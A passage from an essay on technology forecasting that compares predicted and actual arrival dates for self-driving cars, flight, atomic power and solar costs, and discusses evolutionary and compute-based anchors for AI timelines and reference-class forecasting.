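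That is a fair answer to anyone who says an ability is absent, but a forecaster needs to know whether a partial ability will keep growing until it is good enough.

### Self-driving cars and the march of nines

Self-driving cars are a useful case because early success led to further progress. Two years after the 2005 desert race, six robot cars finished a course in a mock city with other traffic. The leader of the team that won the desert race later started Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo.

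The forecasts that followed were still much too early. Mitchell collected several for 2020. In a 2015 headline, the *Guardian* predicted that its readers would be permanent backseat drivers from 2020, and in 2016 *Business Insider* expected 10 million self-driving cars on the road by then. In 2019 Elon Musk promised over a million Teslas with full self-driving within a year. None of this had happened when Mitchell wrote in mid-2021, so Musk's forecast already had a duration ratio above 2.

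By 2026 people in several American cities could hail a car with nobody at the wheel, but most drivers elsewhere still had to drive. The *Guardian*'s forecast of five years therefore has a ratio above 2 as well. A 2015 prediction that a company would open a driverless taxi service to the public in one city by 2020 would have been right, because Waymo did so around Phoenix that year, but that milestone was much smaller than the one most people had in mind.

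In a 2025 interview, Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead computer vision for Tesla's driving software, explained the delay. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability. Reaching 99% adds a second nine, and 99.9% a third. In his experience, each nine takes about as much work as the one before.

Suppose a taxi company needs six nines, or one serious error in a million trips.

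| Trips without a serious error | Trips per error | Share of the work done |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 10 | 1/6 |
| 99% | 100 | 1/3 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 1/2 |
| 99.9999% | 1,000,000 | all |

If the first nine of reliability (90%) took two years, the other five will take ten at the same pace per nine. But an investor who has watched the car go from nothing to 90% in two years may assume that the last 10% will take less than three months. His duration ratio, the actual time divided by his estimate, will be about 45.

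Karpathy's rule summarizes one engineer's experience, and nobody has shown that each nine takes the same amount of work in other fields. The number of nines needed also varies a lot. A person who checks every email before sending it can use an AI that gets one in ten wrong, but when a car's driver's seat is empty, there may be nobody to catch its mistakes in time. Early success is therefore a better guide to the remaining distance when mistakes do little harm.

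### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could already play checkers and do well on intelligence tests, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is known as Moravec's paradox. Early AI researchers had expected the tasks that people find hard to be hard for machines too. Herbert Simon held that everything of interest in cognition takes longer than a tenth of a second, about the time needed to recognise one's mother. His view left out seeing and moving, which people do without effort.

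Moravec's explanation, as Mitchell quotes him, was that the parts of the brain that handle sensing and movement contain "a billion years of experience", and deliberate reasoning is a thin veneer on top. Rodney Brooks, the MIT roboticist, made the same evolutionary argument with dates in a 1991 paper. Fish and other vertebrates appeared about 550 million years ago, humans in roughly their present form about 2.5 million years ago, and writing about 5,000 years ago. On those figures, humans have existed for less than half of one per cent of the time since the first vertebrates. Brooks inferred that reasoning and language must be fairly simple once an animal can sense the world and move about in it.

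Some evidence supports this yardstick. Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021), in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, found the imbalance surprisingly persistent, despite considerable progress with perception. AI has since won a gold medal in olympiad mathematics, but no robot can tidy an unfamiliar kitchen as well as a person.

The order in which computers gained abilities only partly fits evolution's timetable. If the time an ability took to evolve showed how difficult it was, computers should have mastered chess first, conversation second and vision last. In fact, they beat the chess champion in 1997, learned to recognise objects in photographs well in the 2010s, and began to hold fluent conversations in the 2020s. The supply of examples may explain this order better. The web is full of labelled pictures and contains far more text than anyone could read, but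 it has no comparable record of what people's hands feel and do when they fold a shirt. If that is why robots lag behind, they could catch up quickly once companies collect enough data, however long hands took to evolve.

### Why evolutionary time is a poor measure of difficulty

Producing intelligence was not a goal of evolution. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that a bigger brain uses more energy and delays an animal's maturity, and that learning is of little use to an animal that will probably be eaten soon. Much of natural selection also acted on other traits, such as immune defenses against parasites that kept evolving. Reasoning may have come late because it seldom helped animals survive and reproduce, in which case its lateness would be no evidence of how hard it is for engineers to build.

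Brooks's comparison also depends on the starting point. If we count from the first humans, reasoning took 2.5 million years to evolve. But animals had brains for more than 500 million years before that, and none of them reasoned as people do. If we count from the first brains, human reasoning took longer to evolve than flight.

A third problem, which would remain even if the first two were solved, is that anyone who studies how long evolution took to produce intelligent life must live on a planet where it did. Shulman and Bostrom compare a universe where human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life to one where it evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In both, every civilisation that studies its own past will find that intelligence evolved on its planet. A civilisation that concluded from this that intelligence evolves easily could be making the same mistake as lottery winners who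 meet only one another and conclude that most tickets win.

### The hard-steps model

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter used this selection effect to argue that intelligent life is rare. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, set out his reasoning. The Sun will shine steadily for about 10 billion years, and people appeared roughly halfway through. Carter considered three possibilities for how long intelligent life should be expected to take:

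- If it usually takes much less than 10 billion years, people should have appeared when the Earth was young.
- If it usually takes about 10 billion years, the pace of evolution happens to match the lifetime of a star, although the two have nothing directly to do with each other. Carter found this implausible.
- If it usually takes far longer than 10 billion years, nearly all planets run out of time. The few that succeed will tend to do so after a good part of their time has gone, as the Earth did.

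Carter chose the last of these. He proposed that evolution had to pass one or more hard steps. His later paper *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines these as steps that are unlikely to happen in the time available.

The model has a surprising consequence for anyone who wants to read difficulty from dates. If a step is so unlikely that it hardly ever happens in the time available, then on the rare planets where it does happen, it is about equally likely to come at any moment. Several such steps fall along the planet's history like points thrown at random onto a line. If there are n points, they cut the line into n + 1 pieces, and each piece has the same average length. So if life has a window of T years, and evolution gets through all n hard steps,

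average time for each hard step = T ÷ (n + 1)

If a planet has a window of 5 billion years and completes four hard steps within it, each step takes 1 billion years on average, and the time left over also averages 1 billion. The difficulty of the steps doesn't affect these averages, only how many planets succeed.

| Expected time for each of four steps, with no limit | Planets that succeed within 5 billion years | Average time per step where they succeed |
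| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 billion years | about 1 in 250,000 | about 1 billion years |
| 500 billion years | about 1 in 2.4 billion | about 1 billion years |

The economist Robin Hanson (1998) drew out this result in *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, using the example of a person who has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Almost everyone fails, but those who succeed spend about 14 minutes each on the ten-hour and hundred-hour locks. Only the two easiest locks take roughly their usual time.

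Inference's *A Lonely Universe* similarly compares life on Earth to a crow 40 minutes into a 50-minute session of solving puzzles, and concludes that the puzzles the crow solved fastest must be the easiest. Hanson's result rules out that conclusion if we see only the crows that finish, because the hard puzzles then all seem to take about the same time. The reasoning would be sound if we could watch every crow. According to Hanson, life's early start on Earth therefore doesn't show that its origin was easy.

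The time remaining does offer a clue to the number of hard steps. Carter thought life on Earth had 5 billion of its 10 billion years left, so the last piece was half of the line, which suggests two pieces and one step. Later climate models put the end of complex life only 1 to 2 billion years away. If 1 billion years out of 5 remain, the last piece is a fifth of the line and there were about four steps. Watson (2008) also gave four as a best guess, with fewer than about ten as the plausible range, and the blog post *Life Without Hard Steps?* finds that three to nine fit the record reasonably well.

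These numbers would be good news for someone trying to build a mind. If hard steps come about a billion years apart, one or two could have occurred since the first animals with simple nervous systems, but not dozens. The model therefore limits how many very hard problems evolution could have solved on the way from a worm's brain to a human one, but not how hard those problems were.

### Were there any hard steps?

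Mills and colleagues dispute the idea that evolution needed extraordinary luck. They list the five most popular candidates for improbable steps: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, cells with a nucleus, multicellular animals, and humans. Each seems to have happened only once, which is the main reason for thinking them improbable. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, much as the model predicts.

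The even spacing is weaker support than it looks. The formula gives an average over many planets, and the gaps on any one planet should vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 80% of the mean. For the five candidates, the standard deviation is only about 25% to 50% of the mean, so their spacing is more regular than the model predicts. People also drew up these lists after seeing the dates.

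Mills and colleagues give two other reasons why something might seem to have happened only once. The first success may have prevented a second. Once some bacteria had filled the air with oxygen, for instance, the chemistry that produced the first life could no longer take place in the open. Or the same thing may have happened several times, but the other instances left no trace. Plants and algae make food from sunlight using structures that descend from captured bacteria, and biologists long treated that capture as a single event more than a billion years ago. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had separately captured bacteria about 100 million years ago. Scientists know of only three such species, and if these had lived and died out a billion years earlier, nobody would know that the second capture had happened.

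Mills and colleagues suggest that each new form of life appeared fairly soon after conditions on Earth allowed it. Large animals, for example, need oxygen, and the atmosphere took billions of years to accumulate enough. The researchers propose this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and don't claim to have disproved that model.

On either account, a forecaster of AI can't conclude that an ability is ten times harder because it took evolution ten times as long. If Carter was right, long gaps in the record reflect the length of the window and the number of steps. If Mills and colleagues are right, the gaps reflect the slow chemistry of rocks and air, which engineers don't have to wait for.

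### Evidence that survives the selection effect

Some facts about evolution are still informative because our existence does not depend on them. Humans and octopuses last shared an ancestor at least 560 million years ago, a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses went on to evolve large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows evolved intelligence on a separate line, and one named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Humans had to come from a line that produced intelligence, but we could have existed even if octopuses and crows had not become clever. Shulman and Bostrom therefore count these animals as evidence that the early stages of intelligence are not extremely hard to evolve.

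They also point out the limits of this evidence. All these animals inherited nerve cells from the same ancestor, so nerve cells could have evolved by luck. No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, so the last steps towards it could still be the hard ones. Mills and colleagues would answer that humans may have prevented others from reaching it by driving their nearest rivals to extinction.

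Philosophers disagree about whether our own existence counts as evidence. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or 1,000 if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms.

- On the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of whichever group exists. Everyone would be in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% would be after tails, so heads is 100 times as likely.
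- The self-indication assumption adds that your existence favours tails in the first place, because tails creates 100 times as many people. The two effects cancel out and the chances are even.

The second assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because a universe where it does contains far more people in our position. Shulman and Bostrom warn that the assumption favours this view almost regardless of what biologists find, which many people will consider a reason to distrust it. Under the first assumption, the biological evidence matters, and they think it is still compatible with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* quotes their overall conclusion that selection effects "do not cripple the evolutionary argument". That conclusion supports the claim that engineers can build human-level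 AI, but doesn't show when.

### Evolution as an upper limit on computing

A few researchers tried to derive a date from evolution by estimating how much computing it would take to repeat it. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that the world's animals have about 10²⁵ nerve cells. Simulating that many cells through a billion years of evolution in a single year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The fastest computer of the time could perform 10¹⁶. Speeds were growing tenfold every 6.7 years, so a century of the same growth would have brought computers only to the bottom of that range.

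Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used a similar estimate in a 2020 report on when to expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. She compared the computing needed to train such an AI with several quantities from biology. The largest, the evolution anchor, was about 10⁴¹ operations, her estimate of all the computing done by the nervous systems of our ancestors and the animals around them.

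Epoch AI has estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, which it released in 2025. The evolution anchor is 2 × 10¹⁴ times larger. If the largest training runs grew fivefold every year, they would reach it after

log(2 × 10¹⁴) ÷ log(5) ≈ 20 years

or in about 2045. Such growth could hardly last that long. If Grok 4 cost $500 million to train, a run of 10⁴¹ operations at the same price per operation would cost 10²³ dollars, roughly a billion times what the world economy produces in a year. Prices would have to fall enormously as well. If training runs only doubled each year, they would take about 48 years to get there.

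Cotra treated the anchor as a conservative bound because it assumes that researchers will find nothing better than blind trial and error. She gave it about a tenth of the weight in her forecast, whose median date for transformative AI was around 2050. In 2022 she moved that date to around 2040.

Researchers should be able to improve on evolution, for instance by selecting only for intelligence, but nobody knows by how much. Shulman and Bostrom thought the improvement could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. The selection effect, however, could increase the work needed, because if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a million, researchers might have to repeat the process a million times before it worked.

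| Assumption | Operations needed | Time from Grok 4, at fivefold growth a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence evolves on one planet in a million | 10⁴⁷ | 29 years |
| Cotra's estimate | 10⁴¹ | 20 years |
| Researchers save 5 factors of ten | 10³⁶ | 13 years |
| Researchers save 10 factors of ten | 10³¹ | 6 years |
| Researchers save 25 factors of ten | 10¹⁶ | passed decades ago |

In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach, arguing that evolution and engineers use computing so differently that the amount one of them needed is no guide to when the other will succeed. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year engineers learned to supply a computer with 20 watts. In his view, the computing needed for AGI falls as researchers understand the problem better.

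His objection is strong against using an anchor to estimate a likely year, but weaker against using one to set an upper limit, since Cotra needed only to assume that researchers would do no worse than evolution. Even that assumption fails if evolution on Earth was lucky, and without it there is no upper limit.

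## When is the distance overestimated instead?

Forecasters have also placed milestones much too far away. In the best-known cases, experts called flight, space travel or atomic power impossible a few years before someone achieved it. Some of these remarks changed as people repeated them, and a few were never forecasts. Better evidence comes from experiments on how people extend a rising trend and comparisons of forecast and actual energy costs.

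### Failures of nerve and imagination

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke collected cases of experts who wrongly called something impossible (quoted at length in Arsov, 2025, *Quotes*). Clarke thought the most common mistake was a "failure of nerve", in which someone has all the relevant facts but can't accept the conclusion that follows from them.

One of Clarke's examples is a Professor Bickerton, who argued in 1926 that no rocket could reach the moon. A gram of matter needs about 15,180 calories to escape the earth's gravity, and a gram of nitroglycerine releases fewer than 1,500. Bickerton concluded that the explosive couldn't even lift itself off the planet. But the fuel doesn't have to escape, because a rocket can burn many grams of it near the ground to send one gram to the moon, as a Soviet rocket did 33 years later. Clarke blamed such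 errors on a lack of courage, though Bickerton's looks more like a mistake in physics.

Clarke called the other mistake a "failure of imagination", in which an expert reasons well from known facts but doesn't allow for a vital one that nobody has discovered yet. *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), an abridged reprint of his chapter on the subject, takes its main example from the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that people could never learn what the stars are made of. Scientists later learned this with the spectroscope, which identifies chemical elements from the light they give off.

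Clarke looked for failed predictions, so his collection can't show how often experts are too pessimistic. He didn't count the scientists who correctly dismissed perpetual motion machines. He also wrote that his only concern was "with what, not with when". Most of his examples are claims that something would never happen, so they have no duration ratio.

Arthur C. Clarke's own forecasts are easier to score because he gave dates for three events in his first novel, *Prelude to Space*, which he wrote in 1947.

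| Milestone | Clarke's date | Actual date | Duration ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A rocket hits the moon | 1959 | 1959 | 1.0 |
| People orbit the earth | 1970 | 1961 | 0.6 |
| People land on the moon | 1978 | 1969 | 0.7 |

Clarke recalled that most people thought these dates wildly optimistic. In a 1999 foreword, he said he had never expected to see the moon landings in his lifetime, yet he would have been only 60 in 1978. He may not have believed his novel's dates, or he may have misremembered how cautious he had been.

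### Wilbur Wright's despair

The Wright brothers flew a powered aeroplane in December 1903. A little over two years earlier, Wilbur Wright had said that it wouldn't happen for a very long time, though accounts differ on how long he said it would take.

| Version | Where it comes from | Duration ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not in our lifetime | Wilbur's later account | about 0.06, if he meant 40 years |
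| Not for 50 years | Wilbur's speech in Paris, November 1908 | about 0.05 |
| Not for a thousand years | Orville's later memory | about 0.002 |

Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes the "lifetime" version of Wilbur Wright's remark about human flight and suggests that the remark became more exaggerated with retelling. Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions* traces the "50 years" version to Wilbur's acceptance of a gold medal, where he joked that the experience had put him off making predictions. Time prints the "thousand years" version as a direct quotation from 1901. All three versions are recollections, but Wilbur was much too pessimistic in each.

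He had reasons to be pessimistic. The glider that the brothers tested in the summer of 1901 produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated, and it sometimes turned the wrong way. They began to suspect that the published figures for air pressure on wings were wrong. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel in their bicycle shop and tested more than 200 wing shapes in about two months. The glider they designed from the results was roughly twice as efficient as any before it.

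Wilbur had treated a failure he couldn't explain as a sign that flight was extremely difficult. The failure was partly due to wrong numbers, which two careful people could replace in a few weeks. His case also counts against the idea that people are always too optimistic about their own projects.

In 1903 the *New York Times* made a joke that people often quote as a far more pessimistic forecast, that a working flying machine would take one to ten million years. It appeared in the editorial *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly* on 9 October, two days after Samuel Langley's machine fell into the Potomac River. The full sentence says that if a bird needs a thousand years to evolve from rudimentary wings to easy flight, or ten thousand from no wings at all, then mathematicians and mechanics might manage it in a million or more. The writer clearly thought Langley was wasting his time, but probably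 had no date in mind, so a duration ratio for the editorial would be meaningless.

The astronomer Simon Newcomb made a more serious argument. According to *They Wouldn't Believe*, he published an article against human flight on 22 October 1903, less than two months before the Wrights succeeded. Clarke quotes him as claiming to have shown that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could carry a person long distances through the air. Newcomb allowed that a new discovery might change this, but he failed to see that the Wrights didn't need one.

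### Rutherford's "moonshine"

The physicist Ernest Rutherford spoke about splitting atoms at a British Association meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933. Two days later, Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) reported that he had called hopes of releasing the atom's energy "moonshine". *Overconfident Pessimism*, an online essay about such forecasts, quotes him as saying that anyone who expects a source of power from transforming atoms is talking moonshine.

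In another version of the remark, Rutherford limited his claim to "the means at present at our disposal" and "our present knowledge". With that condition he was right, because physicists in 1933 split atoms by firing protons at them, and most of the protons missed, so the experiment used far more energy than it released. If this version is accurate, he was describing the technology of 1933 and made no forecast of when it would improve. But Clarke writes that Rutherford often made fun of people who expected atomic power, so Rutherford probably did think it was far off.

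The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times*. American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* reports that on 12 September 1933, near Russell Square in London, he realised that neutrons might succeed where protons had failed. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel it. If an atom absorbed one neutron and released two, those two could split two more atoms, then four, then eight. After 80 doublings, the number of splitting atoms would be about 10²⁴, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium.

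Szilard had thought of a mechanism within a day, but he didn't know of any material that would behave this way. Chemists in Berlin split uranium at the end of 1938, and Enrico Fermi's team ran the first chain reaction in Chicago on 2 December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's speech. *Overconfident Pessimism* puts the first reactor 18 years after the speech, which fits the date a reactor first generated electricity, 1951.

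Clarke thought that without the war, atomic power might have taken most of a century. Nobody can test that, but if he was right, Rutherford's pessimism would have looked sensible for decades.

*Overconfident Pessimism* argues that scientists often call the future very hard to predict and then declare that some technology is more than 50 years away. Their uncertainty should widen the forecast in both directions, so they can't rule out an early arrival. The essay quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that flight and atomic energy looked 50 years off or impossible both when they were a century away and when they were five years away.

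A forecaster who always says "50 years", like the physicist who always puts fusion 20 years away, underestimates the distance at first and overestimates it near the end. But Yudkowsky chose his examples to make a point. One reader replied that in 1964, five years before the first moon landing, people could see that it was only a few years away.

### Straight lines and rising curves

Psychologists have found a more systematic reason why people might expect a milestone too late. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue series that grew by a constant factor. One was a pollution index that rose over successive years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so five years later the index should be about 22,000.

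Wagenaar and Sagaria reported that most people guessed far too low when asked to extend an exponentially growing series. It was not unusual for two thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. The faster a series grew, the more participants underestimated it. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand didn't help, and neither did experience with growing quantities in daily life.

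The error in time can be much smaller than the error in quantity. Suppose someone guesses that the index will reach 2,200 in five years, a tenth of the right answer, and expects it to keep growing at the rate this implies. He will think it takes about nine years to reach 22,000 instead of five, which gives a duration ratio of about 0.5. Someone who instead adds the last yearly increase of 93 every year will expect it to take about 235 years, a ratio of 0.02.

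These participants saw numbers from an exponential process. A technology forecaster has to judge whether a trend will continue and what level the milestone requires, and could be wrong about either.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil built a theory of the future on this bias. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he argued that people expect the current pace of progress to continue, although the pace itself keeps rising. He estimated that it doubles every ten years. If each decade counts at the pace it reaches by its end, the twenty-first century will contain

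10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460

years of progress at the pace of 2000. This is where his claim of about 20,000 years of progress in one century comes from.

The sum is correct, but nobody has a unit for measuring "a year of progress" across all technologies. Even exponential progress can take a long time to reach a milestone that requires an enormous improvement. If a task needs a million times more computing power, and computing power doubles every two years, the task is 40 years away. Self-driving cars had this problem with reliability.

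Kurzweil corrected for linear thinking more deliberately than almost anyone, but many of his dates were still too early. In 1999 he predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking to computers, but most people were still typing. Armstrong and colleagues asked nine volunteers to judge his predictions for 2009. Of their 531 judgements, 43% were "true" or "weakly true", 46% were "false" or "weakly false", and the rest were undecided. Dan Luu gave a similar list a score of 7%, while Kurzweil gave himself 86% in a 2010 review. When Armstrong repeated the exercise with predictions for 2019, volunteers judged only about a quarter of them true or weakly true.

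The scores for Kurzweil's predictions, like those for Kahn and Wiener's list of innovations, can't show that any date was too late. They do show that expecting exponential progress can lead people to underestimate the distance to a milestone. Kurzweil had some success extending trends in computing hardware, but less in predicting when people would use it in a particular way.

Ray Kurzweil's most important forecast can't be judged yet. In 1999 he predicted that machines would match human intelligence by 2029. That was far earlier than most AI researchers expected when AI Impacts first surveyed them in 2016, but their estimates have since moved closer to his.

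### The price of solar power

Forecasts of energy costs are better evidence, because anyone can compare the predicted cost with the actual one. In *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (2022), Rupert Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from the large computer models that governments use to plan climate policy. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and every projection was below 6%. Costs actually fell by about 15% a year.

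We can convert these rates into duration ratios by choosing a milestone. Suppose it is the year when a solar power system costs a fifth of what it did in 2010, and each rate continues until then.

| Yearly fall in cost | Cost in 2020, compared with 2010 | Time to reach one fifth | Duration ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.6% (average projection) | 77% | 61 years | 0.16 |
| 6% (above every projection) | 54% | 26 years | 0.4 |
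| 15% (actual) | 20% | 10 years | 1 |

The average projection overestimated the distance about sixfold, and all 2,905 projections erred in the same direction. But the projections weren't independent. Modellers often reused the same assumptions, including a "floor" below which they didn't let the cost fall. The cost of solar power fell below several of these floors.

Solar is also an extreme case. In *Comparing Expert Elicitation and Model-based Probabilistic Technology Cost Forecasts for the Energy Transition* (2021), Jing Meng and colleagues compared the cost ranges that experts had given in interviews for six energy technologies with what simple statistical models would have predicted from the data available at the time. One model assumes that costs fall by a fixed percentage each year, and another that they fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles.

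The models' ranges included the actual 2019 costs much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were closer to the truth. But all the methods underestimated progress for almost every technology. Meng and colleagues suggest that government policies and market changes sped up the whole energy sector, which no one could have fully anticipated from expert judgment or past data.

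Linear thinking doesn't fully explain why the experts were too pessimistic, because forecasts from formulas that assume steady exponential progress were also too pessimistic, though less so. The pattern doesn't hold for all energy technologies. Nuclear power stations have become more expensive in many countries, and fusion is decades behind early predictions.

### Amara's law

People often quote Amara's law, which seems to predict both kinds of error. The law is that we tend to overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. It is named after Roy Amara, who led the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California. It is unclear when he first said it.

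Similar sayings are older than most of the quotations credited to him. In a 1965 book, the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider cited "a modern maxim" that people overestimate what they can do in one year and underestimate what they can do in five or ten. Great Aviation Quotes notes the resemblance to Neil Armstrong's 1969 speech to Congress, in which he said that we predict too much for the next year and far too little for the next ten.

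Licklider's version is about what people will achieve by a certain time, so it applies to arrival dates. If it is right, people underestimate the distance to near milestones and overestimate the distance to far ones. Amara's version is about how much a technology changes the world, not when it arrives.

Suppose someone predicts in 2000 that delivery drones will arrive in 2010, replace a tenth of delivery vans within five years and replace a third within thirty. The duration ratio is 2 if drones arrive in 2020 and 0.5 if they arrive in 2005. Either way, they might replace 1% of vans within five years of arriving and half of them within thirty. The forecast of their effects would then fit Amara's law, whether the forecaster underestimated or overestimated the wait. The law is therefore neither equivalent to the claim that people underestimate the distance to milestones nor evidence against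 it.

Early users of Delphi surveys made a claim closer to Licklider's. Harold Linstone, who edited *The Delphi Method* (1975) with Murray Turoff, warned that forecasters tend to be too optimistic about the near future and too pessimistic about the distant one. He thought that they overlook the work of putting a system into use when forecasting the near future, and that they assume a problem will stay unsolved in the distant future because they can't see how anyone will solve it.

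The evidence that people overestimate the distance is mixed. Assessors judged that most of the life science topics forecast for after 2010 in Japan's 1992 survey had arrived early, at least in part, but hardly any of the energy or space topics had. Herbert Simon's twenty-year forecast of human-level AI was far too optimistic, although by Linstone's rule it should have been too cautious.

The hype cycle, which the consultancy Gartner has published since 1995, is a more detailed version of the same idea. On its chart, expectations of a new technology rise quickly to a peak, collapse into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climb slowly to a plateau as people learn to use it.

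Few technologies seem to follow this path. The investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's annual charts from 2000 to 2016 and found more than 200 technologies, over 50 of which appeared in only one year. *The Economist* (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Losing Hype*, estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go from excitement through disappointment to wide use, and that six in ten of those that reach the disappointment stage never recover.

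The results of these tests depend on which technologies they include and how they measure expectations, for example by counting news articles. A curve of public excitement can't show whether a forecast date was right. But Gartner also estimates how many years each technology will take to reach the plateau, and someone could score those estimates like any other forecast.

### What decides the direction of the error?

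Several conditions might explain why forecasters placed solar power too far away and fusion too near. Some have better evidence than others.

How much effort people put in has the strongest support. Suppose a milestone needs 40 years of work at today's level, and a forecaster assumes that this level won't change. If the effort doubles every five years instead, the milestone arrives after

5 × log₂(1 + 40 × 0.693 ÷ 5) ≈ 14 years

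and the duration ratio is about 0.3. If the effort halves every 20 years, all the work that people ever do adds up to only about 29 years at today's level, and the milestone never arrives. The sum assumes that twice the effort brings twice the progress, which isn't true when one step has to wait for another.

Real cases fit this pattern. Solar costs fell fast while production grew quickly, and American fusion funding dropped below the minimum that planners thought could ever produce a power plant. Spending on space rose enormously in the 1960s. Clarke admitted that space enthusiasts like him had overestimated the time needed and underestimated the cost, and that in the 1930s nobody would have believed such sums could become available. But cause and effect are hard to separate. Cheaper solar panels attract more buyers, and governments may cut funding because progress has been slow.

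A milestone should also arrive earlier when there are many independent routes to it, because only one of them has to succeed. By 1903 several inventors were trying to fly, and Langley's failure did not delay the Wrights. The reasoning is sound, but how much it matters for real forecasts is conjecture. Nobody appears to have checked, across a large set of milestones, whether those with more routes arrived earlier than forecast.

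Whether scientists already understand how to reach the milestone also matters, but probably more for the size of the error than for its direction. Rocket engineers had worked out the main principles of space travel by the 1920s, and the dates Clarke predicted twenty years later were all within nine years of the truth. When a milestone depends on an idea nobody has had yet, that idea may come tomorrow or not for a century. Sheep cloning arrived years before Japanese experts expected it, while Simon's thinking machines arrived decades later than he expected. A forecast based on known methods will be too late if someone finds a shortcut, and too early if those methods don't work. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on selected examples.

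It probably matters a great deal whether the milestone is an invention or its widespread use, and there is some evidence for this. One reader of *Overconfident Pessimism* complained that we still have no economical flying cars, and added that doing something cheaply a million times is much harder than doing it once at great expense. Another replied that engineers had already invented flying cars, and that the missing part was a transport system with safe pilots, automation and rules. Robotaxis and office computers also took many years to spread after they first worked. Later Japanese surveys, which asked more often about widespread use, had fewer full successes.

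Solar power is an exception, because it spread much faster than most forecasters expected. A solar panel is a small product that factories make in huge numbers, and a buyer can install one without redesigning the electricity grid. Each new batch gives manufacturers a chance to cut the cost. A fusion plant, by contrast, is a vast construction project that engineers may repeat only a few times in a decade. Meng and colleagues tested models that predicted lower costs for 2030 than experts did for technologies made of small repeated units, and higher costs for the rest. If the models are right, forecasters should expect to be too pessimistic about products that factories can make by the million and too optimistic about large projects built one at a time.

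## How can the remaining distance be estimated better?

A forecaster who suspects that people expect a certain kind of milestone too soon still has to decide how many years to add. She can find out how late similar projects ran, extend a trend, work out what a long run of failures implies, or measure how far the technology has come. These methods need different data and go wrong for different reasons.

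### How late did similar projects run?

In the mid-1970s Daniel Kahneman was helping to write a course on decision-making for Israeli schools. He asked each team member to write down how long the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then he asked one of them, an expert on school courses, how long similar teams had needed. The expert, who had just written down about two years himself, said that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team finished eight years later, a duration ratio of about 4.

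Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who studies business strategy, later turned this lesson into a procedure, now called reference-class forecasting. A planner chooses a set of similar past cases, finds out how much longer each took than its forecast, and adjusts the new forecast to match. Suppose a city expects to dig a rail tunnel in six years, and ten comparable tunnels had these duration ratios:

0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 2.0, 4.0

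The median tunnel took 1.25 times as long as forecast, so the city has about an even chance of finishing within 7.5 years. Eight of the ten took no more than 1.6 times as long, so the city would have an 80% chance of keeping a promise to finish within 9.6 years.

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher, has collected records of thousands of large projects, mostly of their costs. In 2004 the British transport ministry used his figures to advise railway planners to add 40% to their estimated cost for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% for an 80% chance.

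A few disasters can account for an average overrun. Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier studied 1,471 computing projects, which cost 27% more than planned on average. One in six was a disaster, and on average these ran 200% over budget and took almost 70% longer than planned. The other projects must therefore have come in slightly under budget on average. A manager who adds 27% to every budget will set aside too much for most projects and far too little for the disasters. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed, because extreme results are much more common than a bell curve would predict. A planner with records of only ten tunnels may not have seen any of the extreme overruns, which matter most.

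People can also have a good reference class and ignore it. Farmer and Lafond (2015) mention in *How predictable is technological progress?* that American forecasts of the cost of nuclear power were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. A forecaster who had multiplied each new estimate by three would have done much better.

As with the students whom Buehler and colleagues studied, a reference class may remove a general bias without showing which project will be late.

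The method is hardest to use for a milestone that nobody has reached before, because people can't agree on what it resembles. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, tries several classes for AGI, which he defines as software that can do virtually any intellectual task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He illustrates the problem with invented figures:

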